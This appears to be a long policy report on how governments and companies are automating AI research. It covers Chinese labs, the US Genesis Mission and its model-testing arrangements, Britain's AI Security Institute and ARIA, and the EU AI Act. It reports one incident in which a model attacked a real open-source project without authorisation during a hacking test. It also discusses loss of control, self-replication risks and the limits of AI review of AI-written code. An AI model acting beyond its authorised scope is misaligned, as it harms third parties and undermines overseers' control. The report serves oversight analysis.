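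The Los Angeles Times reported in *China's AI blitz puts OpenAI and Anthropic in a 'death zone'* (2026) that Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, one of five strong Chinese models in eight weeks, appeared to match or exceed Fable 5. The analyst Poe Zhao told the newspaper that China now seemed to have a repeatable system for producing models close to the frontier, whereas DeepSeek's success in early 2025 had looked like an exception.

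General benchmarks may understate how far Chinese models trail American ones in the skills needed to automate research. An agent that runs experiments has to stay on course for hours or days. Digital Today reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 13.0 on SWE-Marathon, a test of long and difficult software tasks, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 26.0. At the time, GLM-5.2 was the top open model on Artificial Analysis's general index.

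Comparisons of released models also leave out the models companies use only internally, such as the three unreleased models that METR studied at Anthropic. Chinese companies may hold back strong models too. The gap between the best internal systems on each side would decide who automates research first, but outsiders cannot measure it.

China has an advantage on price. In tests by Artificial Analysis, a complex workload cost $0.03 with DeepSeek's V4 Flash and $3.15 with Fable 5, or 105 times as much. A lab could run many cheap agents for the cost of one expensive agent. This helps if the cheap agents succeed often enough and someone can tell which attempts worked, but not on long tasks that the cheap agents always fail. Donald Trump has cited competition with China as a reason not to restrict American models too much.

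### Automating research with fewer chips

The United States restricts exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. Liang called computing power the biggest constraint and said the main gap with the US was in access to resources rather than technical knowledge, according to Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*. Grunewald similarly said that Chinese researchers are very good at getting performance from scarce hardware but still feel the shortage.

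Automated research needs chips twice, first to run the agents and then to run the experiments they propose. Cheap models reduce the first cost, but the second can cancel much of the benefit. Suppose a research project takes 5 days of human work and 10 days of computing, and agents make the human part ten times faster. A lab with half as many chips needs 20 days of computing for the same project. The speed-ups would be

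(5 + 10) / (0.5 + 10) ≈ 1.43 for the first lab, and (5 + 20) / (0.5 + 20) ≈ 1.22 for the second

Identical agents would speed up the first lab by 43% and the second by 22%. So if Chinese labs have fewer chips per researcher, automating the human work could widen the American lead even if the Chinese labs' agents were just as good.

Scarcity also makes efficiency research more valuable, and Chinese companies have done a lot of it. According to 李, Alibaba reported that the design of its Qwen3.8-Flash model cut training costs by almost 90%. If that saving also applied to experiments, a lab could run nearly ten times as many on the same chips. But Alibaba published the design, so American labs can copy it.

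The other way around the restrictions is to use Chinese chips. Z.ai, which has been on the US export control list since January 2025, trained GLM-5.2 entirely on Huawei chips, Digital Today reported. Alibaba's next AI chip, the Zhenwu V900, should enter mass production in early 2027. Wu said it would be three times as powerful as its predecessor and that up to 500,000 could work together.

Agents may also help write the large amount of specialised software that new chips need. Nvidia has long benefited from having far more of this software than its competitors. Qwen3.8-Max's work on the unfamiliar T-Head chip suggests that a model can now write some of it. Similar results across many programs would weaken the effect of the chip restrictions, even without better chips.

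Little is known about how much computing power Chinese labs have. According to ChinaTalk, Liang told investors that DeepSeek needed Huawei's chips less than its competitors did because it could "acquire some noncompliant chips", but he didn't say how many. The *ZGCM-1* team used Nvidia's H100, which the US restricted in October 2022, and Chinese companies have also rented restricted chips in data centres abroad. Official export figures would not include smuggled or rented chips. No major Chinese lab has published anything like Anthropic's breakdown of how much computing power goes to AI-driven research.

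### Warnings about self-improving AI

Chinese scientists have addressed self-improvement more directly than Chinese officials. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, a group of Chinese and Western scientists agreed on several "red lines" for AI, including that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. The signatories included Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu.

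Officials have usually warned about loss of control in general terms. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in September 2024, lists the risk that future AI might acquire resources by itself, replicate and try to take control from people. In January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to a car and said nobody can accelerate with confidence unless the brakes are under control. These statements show the government takes the danger seriously, at least in principle, but they don't specify how much of its own research a company may hand over to AI.

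The companies differ in how much they discuss safety. One of Z.ai's four priorities is safety constraints that grow with a model's abilities. "The Last AI Built by Humans" calls for verified test environments to check each update before anyone deploys it. According to ChinaTalk, the possible dangers of AGI never came up in DeepSeek's four-hour investor meeting.

The scientists' red line requires both human approval and human assistance. Alibaba's staff presumably approved the month of automated runs before it began, which would meet the first requirement, but the company advertised the absence of human assistance as an achievement.

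## The United States government: the Genesis Mission and other federal programmes

On November 24, 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, a national effort to speed up science with AI. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), describes a race for global dominance in AI and calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The mission mostly applies AI to other sciences and leaves AI research to the companies.

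The Department of Energy carries out the mission. It oversees 17 national laboratories, which have some of the world's fastest supercomputers and decades of scientific data. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, directs the work, and the president's science adviser coordinates the other agencies.

### The platform and its deadlines

The order's central project is the American Science and Security Platform, a shared system of supercomputers, datasets, AI models for particular sciences, AI agents and robotic laboratories. If a chemist wanted a better battery material, an agent on the finished platform could search old measurements for candidates, simulate a hundred of them on a supercomputer, send the best five to a robotic laboratory and use the results to pick the next five. Today a chemist might need separate accounts at several institutions to do the same work.

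The deadlines run from the day Trump signed the order.

| Deadline | Date | What the order requires |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | January 23, 2026 | A list of at least 20 national science and technology challenges |
| 90 days | February 22 | A survey of available federal and industry computing |
| 120 days | March 24 | A first set of data and models, and a plan for adding more |
| 240 days | July 22 | A review of robotic laboratories that AI could direct |
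| 270 days | August 21 | An attempt to demonstrate an "initial operating capability" for at least one challenge |
| 1 year | November 24 | A first annual report to the president |

The department demonstrated the platform a month early, at a summit in Washington on July 22. The demonstration was a pre-recorded video, which disappointed some of the audience, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*. The video showed how a user can pick an AI model, generate an access key and start work without waiting for procurement. A single sign-on lets people from laboratories, universities and companies use the same system. Gina Tourassi of Oak Ridge National Laboratory said her colleagues had spent months on the technical and administrative aspects of this shared access.

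The order required the Department of Energy to "seek" to demonstrate the platform's initial operating capability on at least one national challenge, which goes further than making access easier. Neither the department's announcement that day (Department of Energy, 2026) nor a later department newsletter reports that the platform had reached this capability. Because the order only required the department to "seek" a demonstration, the department arguably met the deadline, but on a lenient reading.

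The newsletter has better evidence of progress at individual laboratories. At Brookhaven National Laboratory, AI helped scientists find two biomolecules that capture terbium, a rare-earth metal. The laboratory hopes to cut the extraction of critical minerals from more than 500 chemical steps to fewer than five.

### What doubling productivity would mean

The mission's best-known goal isn't in the executive order. It comes from the department's launch statement, *Energy Department Launches Historic Genesis Mission to Drive AI-Powered Scientific Revolution*, which promises to double the "productivity and impact" of American science and engineering within a decade. If productivity grew at a steady rate, this would require

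2^(1/10) − 1 ≈ 7.2% a year

Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that Gil has also spoken of accelerating research a hundredfold. Both claims could be right if AI makes some simulations a hundred times faster while most of the country's research still has to wait for experiments, funding and people, which would limit the overall speedup as Amdahl's law describes.

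The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes the goal as doubling R&D output, which is different from raising productivity. A country that spent twice as much on research and got twice as many discoveries would have doubled its output without raising its productivity.

The order requires annual reports on "measurable scientific advances, publications, and prototype technologies". Publication counts are likely to have the same weakness as the AI companies' counts of code. AI makes papers easier to write, so the number of papers could double even if researchers discovered little more than before. Comparing similar projects with and without the platform would be more informative.

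### Partners and money

The department announced initial agreements with 24 companies in December 2025, according to the American Institute of Physics. The mission's website lists Nvidia, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business among its collaborators, and Broadband Breakfast also names Anthropic. By July 2026, the mission's consortium had 41 industry, non-profit and philanthropic members, which had pledged more than $800 million. In November, FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reported $2.5 billion in industry commitments and around 70 members.

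Much of this support is computing, model access and tokens. If the companies value tokens at the prices they charge customers, the pledges cost them less than the total.

More than 15 federal agencies have committed over $5 billion to research awards, datasets and facilities. The first year included 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The largest award announced in July was $60 million over three years to speed up nuclear energy projects. The agencies' commitment is about 2.4% of the $205 billion that Alphabet alone plans to spend on AI infrastructure and related projects in 2026.

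### AI for science or AI for AI?

According to the order, the mission's purpose is to "accelerate the application of AI for transformative scientific discovery". In one phrase the order goes further, promising "dramatic acceleration in AI development and utilization". The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* lists 26 topics, including fusion, critical minerals, particle accelerators, nuclear clean-up and water supply, but none is the automation of AI research. The list later grew to 33 with additions such as the analysis of space data.

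Gil made the same point in FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*, calling the mission "AI for something — for science, for engineering". He said the department is asking high-energy physicists to take AI seriously in their own field, not telling them to become AI researchers.

The government wants to automate research, mostly in physics, chemistry and biology. The order calls for agents that "automate research workflows", and Gil has described AI systems that would handle everything from the hypothesis to the analysis of results. The description of the work as "AI for discovery, not automation" on the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission* website therefore overstates the difference.

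The department's recent wording may also mislead readers. Its October announcement refers to awards for "Super Intelligence" because an order Trump signed on September 29, 2026 tells agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence". Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* reports that the order temporarily keeps the existing legal definition of AI, so a federal "Super Intelligence" project may be an ordinary machine-learning model, such as one that predicts the shape of RNA.

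### What could help AI companies anyway

Some of the work could still speed up AI development. The microelectronics challenge aims to use AI across chip design, materials and manufacturing, partly to produce more efficient chips for AI. A better manufacturing process could eventually help every AI lab, but it would probably take years to get from a national laboratory into a factory, whereas Google could use AlphaEvolve's faster kernel as soon as it had tested the code. Some chip projects aren't relevant to this. One of the October awards went to Fermilab for chips that survive radiation and extreme cold, which AI data centres have little need for.

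The department's plans for electricity may affect AI research sooner. It wants AI to help test new data-centre technology, make decisions about the power grid 20 to 100 times faster and at least halve the time it takes to deploy nuclear reactors. A lab that has enough chips on order but can't get power for them could run more experiments if it were connected to the grid sooner. However, any transformers and transmission lines it needed would still have to be built.

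The project closest to AI R&D is Genesis-Science-1, a language model that the Department of Energy announced in August 2026 as the first of a series. The department plans to release the model's weights so that laboratories and companies can run and adapt it (Department of Energy, 2026). The department's partner is the start-up Arcee, whose largest earlier model has 400 billion parameters, one-sixth as many as Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max.

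The Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1* describes a training plan in which the model practises in "workbenches" that recreate unfinished research projects, including old code, conflicting logs and failed runs. The model has to decide which result to trust, what to test next and when to restart. Experts then judge whether its conclusion is sound and whether someone else could reproduce it.

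These skills are also useful for training AI. An agent that can fix a failed fusion simulation on a GPU cluster has many of the skills needed to fix a failed training run, and the planned workbenches include the programming tools for Nvidia and AMD chips. The department requires people to approve decisions about safety, security, publication and the use of resources, so the automation is at most AL4 on Epoch AI's scale. Frontier labs already have agents that do such work on their own systems, and they may gain more from the department's examples of difficult scientific work than from the model.

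A second start-up, Reflection AI, will supply open-weight models to the national laboratories, according to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026). This will give the laboratories an alternative to models that companies can change or withdraw.

### Defence and science agencies

FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, expects to put more than $200 million into the Genesis Mission in fiscal 2026 and over $1.3 billion the following year. One of its joint projects with the Department of Energy uses agents to shorten the design, testing and certification of weapon components, such as large metal castings. The agency that maintains US nuclear weapons also plans to have agents invent and test ways of purifying plutonium and show scientists only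 the best ones. The goal is to cut the process from months to days.

DARPA, the Defense Department's agency for high-risk research, has concentrated on software and mathematics. Its TRACTOR programme aims to translate old C code automatically into Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. In the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, the competing systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them without human help. A third programme, expMath, aims to build an AI co-author for mathematicians. Methods from these programmes could improve coding agents, but DARPA's stated goals are secure software and faster progress in mathematics, neither of which requires an AI system that designs its successor.

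The department is also a large customer for commercial AI. Its GenAI.mil service had more than 1.7 million users by the end of August 2026, when it added military versions of ChatGPT and Grok, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil*. These assistants help with documents, planning and logistics, and their wide use doesn't show that AI is doing military research.

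The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's basic research, is putting more than $400 million into 20 test beds for Genesis experiments. It will spend another $100 million preparing datasets for AI. The NSF is also one of four agencies behind a plan for autonomous laboratories, where robots mix and measure samples while software chooses the next experiment. Scientists could run them from anywhere in the country. The laboratories could help AI development indirectly, by discovering materials for better chips.

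### What the government can see inside the companies

The federal government tests companies' models through a small office in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The office was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until it was recently renamed to match the "Super Intelligence" order. In May 2026, it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continue on revised terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

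The agreements allow CAISI to test models before release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre has done more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Companies often provide versions with reduced safeguards or none, because evaluators can't tell whether a model could write an attack if it refuses to try. The agreements also support testing on classified systems, and specialists from other agencies can take part.

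This gives the government substantial access to the models but little information about research automation. To measure automation, it would need records of what agents do inside a company, how much computing they get and how often people correct them. NIST's description of the agreements covers model capabilities, security and the state of international competition, but doesn't mention such records. Testing shortly before release would also be too late to show when research had sped up, because companies use new models internally first.

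Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found that CAISI had stopped publishing research, had no permanent director and had been asked to report informally to a White House office. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. Some critics fear that political or industry pressure will alter CAISI's findings, while others think closer ties to the president could bring more money and influence.

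The centre gets $10 million a year. At API prices, the median OpenAI researcher's $2,400 of agent time a day in October would come to $600,000 over 250 working days, so

$10 million / $600,000 ≈ 17

CAISI's whole budget would pay for the agent use of about 17 such researchers, with nothing left for its own staff. The companies can give the centre free access to models, which helps it run tests but leaves it dependent on the firms it examines.

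Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, added another route to the models through a voluntary arrangement that gives the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before the developer releases them to trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models qualify, according to *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, by the law firm Alston & Bird. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, by the law firm Taft, notes that the order does not authorise mandatory licensing.

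Hacking ability and research ability overlap, since both depend on long stretches of skilled programming, but they are separate thresholds. If a model doubled the speed of a lab's research but fell short of the government's standard for hacking, the order would give officials no claim to see it early.

The administration completed the testing framework in August but hasn't published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). There is good reason to keep the test questions secret, since developers could train on them, but that doesn't justify withholding who takes part or what happens when a model fails, including whether the company can still release it. The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, argues in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that people shouldn't have to accept high-stakes AI systems on trust in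 institutions alone.

In October 2023, President Joe Biden ordered companies to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. The reports would have shown officials which very large training runs were under way, but the threshold would have excluded many of the small experiments that agents now run.

### The proposal for an AI Manhattan Project

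In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like" government programme to race to AGI. The proposal did not require AI to do the research. The commission wanted Congress to fund multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the military to give AI its highest procurement priority.

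Congress hasn't created such a programme. A year later, the order launching the Genesis Mission compared it to the Manhattan Project, but the two are only slightly alike. The Manhattan Project had a single objective, military command and its own secret factories. Genesis divides its money among hundreds of projects, and many of its most capable models will come from private companies.

People who favour a crash programme believe that the first country with AGI could gain a lasting military and economic lead. If so, coming second might be disastrous even after a close race. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, expressed a similar view in an interview, saying, "The risk of not being first is high" (STL.News, *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy*, 2026). Clayton leads the Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force that Trump announced on October 4.

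Security is another argument for government involvement. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that start-ups could not protect the secrets of superintelligence from foreign spies, and predicted that the government would have to intervene. A single national project might also be safer in one respect, because its managers could pause to test a system without losing their lead to an American competitor.

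The largest AI companies no longer need the US government to pay for their computing hardware, so funding is a weaker argument for a government programme than it used to be. The Manhattan Project cost about 0.4% of US economic output in its peak year, which today would be roughly $125 billion. Alphabet alone expects to spend well over that in 2026. A government programme could still help with power-plant permits, security clearances or pooling the companies' chips.

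The first argument against an openly declared American AGI programme is that it could lead China to start racing to AGI. Public evidence that Beijing is already doing so is weak. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that rivals might sabotage such a project rather than let it succeed. Nuclear-armed states have reason to avoid a contest in which the side that expects to lose might strike first.

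A state programme could also slow research. Many researchers at the frontier labs are foreign citizens who couldn't easily get clearance for classified work, and moving teams to secure sites would interrupt their experiments. Secrecy would also weaken outside scrutiny. METR could publish its conclusions about Anthropic but might not be allowed even to name a classified project. A few officials would control an extremely powerful technology, with fewer checks than a company faces from competitors, investors and courts.

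The case for a crash programme depends largely on how long the first country's lead would last. If a rival could catch up within months, the country would be taking all these risks for a brief lead. The case would be much stronger if automated research let the leader pull further ahead every month. METR's doubling at Anthropic is some evidence that the lead would grow, but it doesn't show that rivals couldn't close it, especially if they can copy or steal the methods.

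### Could the state take over a lab?

None of the orders and agreements above gives the government ownership of a frontier lab or control over its research. Agencies buy the companies' products, test some models and contribute data to shared projects. The administration showed that it is willing to own part of a strategic company when it acquired about 10% of Intel, a struggling chipmaker, in August 2025. However, a minority stake involves much less control than running an AI lab would.

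The government can also influence a company without owning it, and an informal request may be enough to affect who can examine a frontier model. In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's testing institute until American agencies had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* attributes the account to Politico, whose sources included a senior US official.

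The Defense Production Act provides stronger powers, allowing a president to put government orders ahead of a company's other customers. A president could use this power to claim computing time or access to a model. Using it to direct a lab's research would be a much larger step and would probably be challenged in court. A government that wanted control might therefore begin with measures short of nationalisation, such as mandatory reporting, security rules for model weights or officials stationed inside the labs.

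The federal government could have a secret project to automate AI research, but no public document shows that it does. A rival to the frontier labs would be hard to build in secret because it would need enormous numbers of chips, a great deal of electricity and researchers whose former colleagues would notice their absence. A classified contract inside an existing company would be easier to hide. The known classified work concerns testing models and designing weapons, and neither is evidence of a hidden programme for RSI.

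### What the new Congress could change

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and their most immediate power will be over funding. The White House requested $1.2 billion for the Department of Energy's AI and quantum office in fiscal 2027, but both chambers rejected the request while Republicans controlled them. A Senate draft from November would provide up to about $468 million for Genesis-related work in three offices. The department is operating on stopgap funding that expires on December 11, so the outgoing Congress may settle the amount or leave it to the next one.

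Gil says that funding limits the mission and that it can't succeed at full scale unless Congress adopts the project as its own. Democrats don't seem hostile to the idea. AIP reported that Deborah Ross, the senior Democrat on the House science committee's energy panel, was enthusiastic about the mission at a hearing but warned that cuts to the department's other research would damage it. In *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis. The new majority could settle the dispute by requiring separate accounts for the mission and protecting existing programmes' budgets.

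Committees could also ask for CAISI's unpublished evaluations and the hidden testing framework. Members of Congress were already asking in August why the centre had stopped publishing. The Super Intelligence Force's report on AI risks and the federal role is due around February 1, 2027, four months after Trump announced the group. The new committees could question the report's authors.

New legal duties for companies would be harder to secure. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that proposed legislation would require evaluations of some models before deployment, and that the earlier voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic didn't provide for public transparency about testing. Congress could also require companies to report how much of their research AI does and how much computing power their AI agents use. Any such law would need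 Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. A committee can subpoena a company's records without either, so hearings may produce comparable figures from the labs well before a law does.

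## Britain, the European Union and other governments

Britain funds AI systems that do laboratory science, and its AI Security Institute studies how AI companies automate their own research. On November 30, 2026, the institute published its primer on how AI is used to build AI. The same day, the government released a four-page letter on the subject from the institute's directors to Prime Minister Andy Burnham.

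### Why progress could speed up or slow down

In the primer, AISI describes a feedback loop in which more capable AI does more research, which produces more capable AI. How far and how fast this will go is uncertain.

Suppose a new generation of models takes 12 months to develop, and each generation makes research 25% faster. The next would take 9.6 months and the one after that about 7.7. But if each generation also needs 30% more research than the last, the next one takes

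12 × 1.3 / 1.25 ≈ 12.5 months

and the one after that about 13. Progress would slow slightly, even though AI was helping more each time.

In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, the directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), warned that progress could speed up substantially as early as 2027. According to Inc. Russia's detailed summary, they also named three things that could slow it down: computing power could run short, new training data could run out, and AI systems might remain unable to interpret ambiguous results by themselves, which is a matter of research taste.

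The directors drew on three years of the institute's own work and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent researchers. They cited Anthropic's figure of 26% for work led by Claude and OpenAI's figure of nearly six agent-workdays per researcher per day, up from about half an agent-workday at the start of the year. They also noted that OpenAI's agent use in September was worth about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares, at API prices. The directors acknowledged that many of their statistics rest on the companies' internal estimates.

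The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes them as believing, though they "remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them. They also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

### Why partial automation is already a concern

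Faster progress could mean that AI able to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons arrives sooner, with less time to test safeguards. AISI adds that as AI does more of the research, each generation of models has more influence on the next.

Automating AI research could cause trouble well before recursive self-improvement. If agents write more code and run more experiments than people can check, a company has to leave the rest of the checking to other AI systems, and the mistakes they miss may affect later models. If agents made 1,000 code changes a day, 10 of them seriously flawed, and people could read only 100 chosen at random, they would find one flawed change on average. If an AI reviewer caught a third of the other nine, six would still get through every day.

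Outsiders may also find out late, because companies use their strongest models internally first and may never release some of them. According to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, the directors warned that signs of RSI might be available only after it had begun.

The primer covers what developers could do and what evidence would help governments and the public keep track. The institute plans to publish, within weeks, draft voluntary standards on monitoring advanced models, transparency about automated research, and risk management. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* promises details before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham wants developers to share what they know about the risks, report incidents quickly and let independent experts check how they manage those risks.

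Those requests are broad, and a useful standard would have to turn them into figures that every company calculates the same way, such as the share of computing power that agents control. Companies would also need to report often, because such figures can change a great deal in six months, as Anthropic's did.

In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), the AI Security Institute noted that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing a model, but it said it was not seeking to mandate requirements.

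### What the institute has tested

The institute's clearest published figure on relevant skills is for software engineering. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from December 2025, states that models completed hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, up from below 5% two years earlier. This figure is now out of date, since OpenAI's agents were completing nearly half of a different set of longer tasks by October 2026.

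The figure comes from the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which also found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. One of these areas was hacking, measured by the length of some tasks models can complete without human direction. Neither measure directly tests how well a model does AI research.

In October 2026, AI Security Institute researchers published a test closer to real research, in which coding agents tried to re-create published biological AI tools from limited information. The institute wanted to know whether controlling access to dangerous tools still works, since withholding a tool offers less protection if an agent can rebuild it from the paper. The same skill would let an agent at a frontier lab quickly reproduce a competitor's published method.

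The institute, whose job is to watch for unauthorised behaviour by AI agents, has itself had difficulty supervising them. During one of its hacking tests in July, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real open-source software project without authorisation. The institute said that no harm resulted. The test ran with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off, so it is weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary research.

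Testing also depends on access to the models. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that when Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the institute was the only non-American government body to get the model for safety testing. The institute published its findings six days after the announcement. More recently, AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. That would be consistent with the White House's reported request in September that American agencies test new models first.

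WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* puts the institute's budget at roughly eight times that of its American counterpart. That budget would pay for the agent use of only about 130 OpenAI researchers at October's median rate.

Britain's latest Budget added £500 million, to be split among frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils.

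### ARIA's AI Scientists

Britain spends much less on AI that does research. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a government body set up in 2023 to fund ambitious and risky projects. ARIA's *AI Scientist Call*, dated October 14, 2025, invited proposals for research using existing AI Scientist systems.

ARIA required each system to handle a whole scientific project, which meant coming up with a hypothesis, designing an experiment, running it (ideally in a fully automated laboratory), interpreting the results and writing a report that places them in the existing literature. Sakana's AI Scientist does much the same for machine learning, where the experiment is a program. ARIA's call also covers experiments with cells, chemicals and materials, which are slower and can fail for reasons that never appear in a log, such as a contaminated sample.

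ARIA had planned to fund five or six projects at up to £500,000 each. According to ARIA's *AI Scientist*, the call drew the largest response in the agency's history, and ARIA doubled the funding from £3 million to £6 million to support 12 projects. The US agencies in the Genesis Mission have committed several hundred times that total.

ARIA's *AI in Science* lists projects on several kinds of laboratory work. Miao Guo's team at King's College London is working on growing protein with microbes, and Andrew Cooper and Gabriella Pizzuto at the University of Liverpool want to give a mobile laboratory robot a better "brain". A University of Oxford team is building a cancer AI Scientist. Lila Sciences, an American company, has a project on nanomaterials.

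Another project, Hermes, aims to find better ways of delivering DNA. Its developers at the research organisation Cultivarium call it a "self-improving AI scientist", a title that could mislead. Hermes may get better at planning deliveries by learning from failed ones, but it isn't designing a successor to the language model it runs on.

ARIA lists these projects as active, so it is too early to judge the programme by its discoveries. The agency presents the call as a way to gather evidence. ARIA (2025) noted that AI had made software engineers much faster and asked whether science would follow, or whether research has its own difficulties that will slow progress. A failed project could help answer that question if the team reports exactly where the AI went wrong. ARIA has also said that the results might lead it to fund the development of AI Scientist systems, as well as their use.

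### The automated laboratory with Google DeepMind

In December 2025, the British government and Google DeepMind announced a partnership that includes an automated materials science laboratory in Britain, which the company planned to open in 2026. Robots would make and measure hundreds of materials a day, and Gemini would help direct the work. One aim is to find materials that superconduct, or carry electricity without resistance, at everyday temperatures and pressures.

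Neither this laboratory nor ARIA's programme automates AI research. A better superconductor could eventually lead to more efficient computers, but only after much more engineering. The partnership also gives British scientists priority access to some of Google's research tools, including AlphaEvolve, but a scientist who uses it to simulate a new battery is automating battery research rather than AI research.

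### RAISE and Europe's own models

The European Union's main programme in this area is RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe. The European Commission launched its pilot in November 2025 with €107 million from the EU's research budget. RAISE is meant to bring together computing power, data, researchers and funding that are now spread across many countries and institutions.

RAISE has two parts, one for using AI in other sciences and one for basic research on AI itself. The second part is closer to AI R&D than anything in ARIA's programme. But paying people to study AI is ordinary research funding, and the research becomes automated only if AI systems take over the work.

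The EU also supports OpenEuroLLM, a project of about 20 companies, universities and computing centres with a budget of €37.4 million to build open models that cover the EU's languages. Recursive's computing agreement with Amazon is worth roughly ten times as much. The Commission has set up the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition to build an open European model with at least 400 billion parameters. These projects could give Europe its own models on which to build research agents, but their stated aim is to produce the models.

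### Does EU law cover automated AI research?

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms to the public or the economy. The European Commission published the details in a voluntary code of practice in July 2025. Companies can follow the code to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

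Companies that follow the code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The code lists automated AI research separately, among the capabilities to consider when identifying risks, along with a model's ability to improve itself. A company should therefore ask whether a model's research skills could contribute to a loss of control, and describe its risk assessment in a report to the EU's AI Office.

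The code does not require a company to measure how much of its research is done by AI, how much computing power its agents control or how much faster its models are improving, so a company could comply fully without producing a figure like Anthropic's 26%.

Another gap concerns models that stay inside a company. The Act mainly covers models that a developer puts on the European market, and it exempts research and development before that point. If a company later sells a model, under the code it should have assessed the risks during development. A model used only for the company's own research might escape the rules entirely, even if it sped up the company's work more than any other model. This matters because companies have unreleased models, including three that METR studied at Anthropic.

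The European Commission can demand information from developers of general-purpose models, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine those that break the rules. It could ask how a model on the European market was developed, including how much of the work AI did.

### Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states

Japan set official target dates for automating science several years ago. Its Moonshot programme, which funds long-term research, aims to develop AI robots that discover scientific principles and solutions in specific fields by 2030, and an automated system that makes important discoveries across the natural sciences by 2050. The goal concerns natural science, so a robot that discovered a new catalyst would meet it without contributing to the development of new AI models.

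The best-known AI investments by South Korea and the Gulf states are for purposes other than automating AI research. South Korea is supporting domestic companies that build large language models, and the United Arab Emirates is backing a huge data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. Automated research could use these models and data centres, but funding them does not commit either government to that use.

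### Which governments are building and which are watching

Britain, the EU, Japan and the United States are all building automation for laboratory science. None of their public programmes aims to automate AI research. Efforts to do that still come from companies.

More governments are monitoring AI, at least in a general sense. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a network for testing advanced AI whose listed members include Britain, the EU, Japan, South Korea and the United States, but no Gulf state. Membership shows an interest in measuring what models can do, though a government can test models thoroughly without knowing how much research they do inside a company.

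Britain is the clearest example of a government that both funds AI Scientists and has an institute directly studying the automation of AI research. It has little prospect of competing with the leading labs. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) notes that Britain can't match the United States or China in computing power or number of developers, and has instead sought a central role in overseeing AI.

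The British institute knows what to ask about automated research, but companies answer its questions voluntarily. The European Commission can demand answers about models sold in Europe, but the code it relies on doesn't cover the figures that would show whether research is speeding up. If the British institute's standards define those figures well, the Commission could ask for them without waiting for a new law.

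## How fast could automation go: the disagreement among outside analysts

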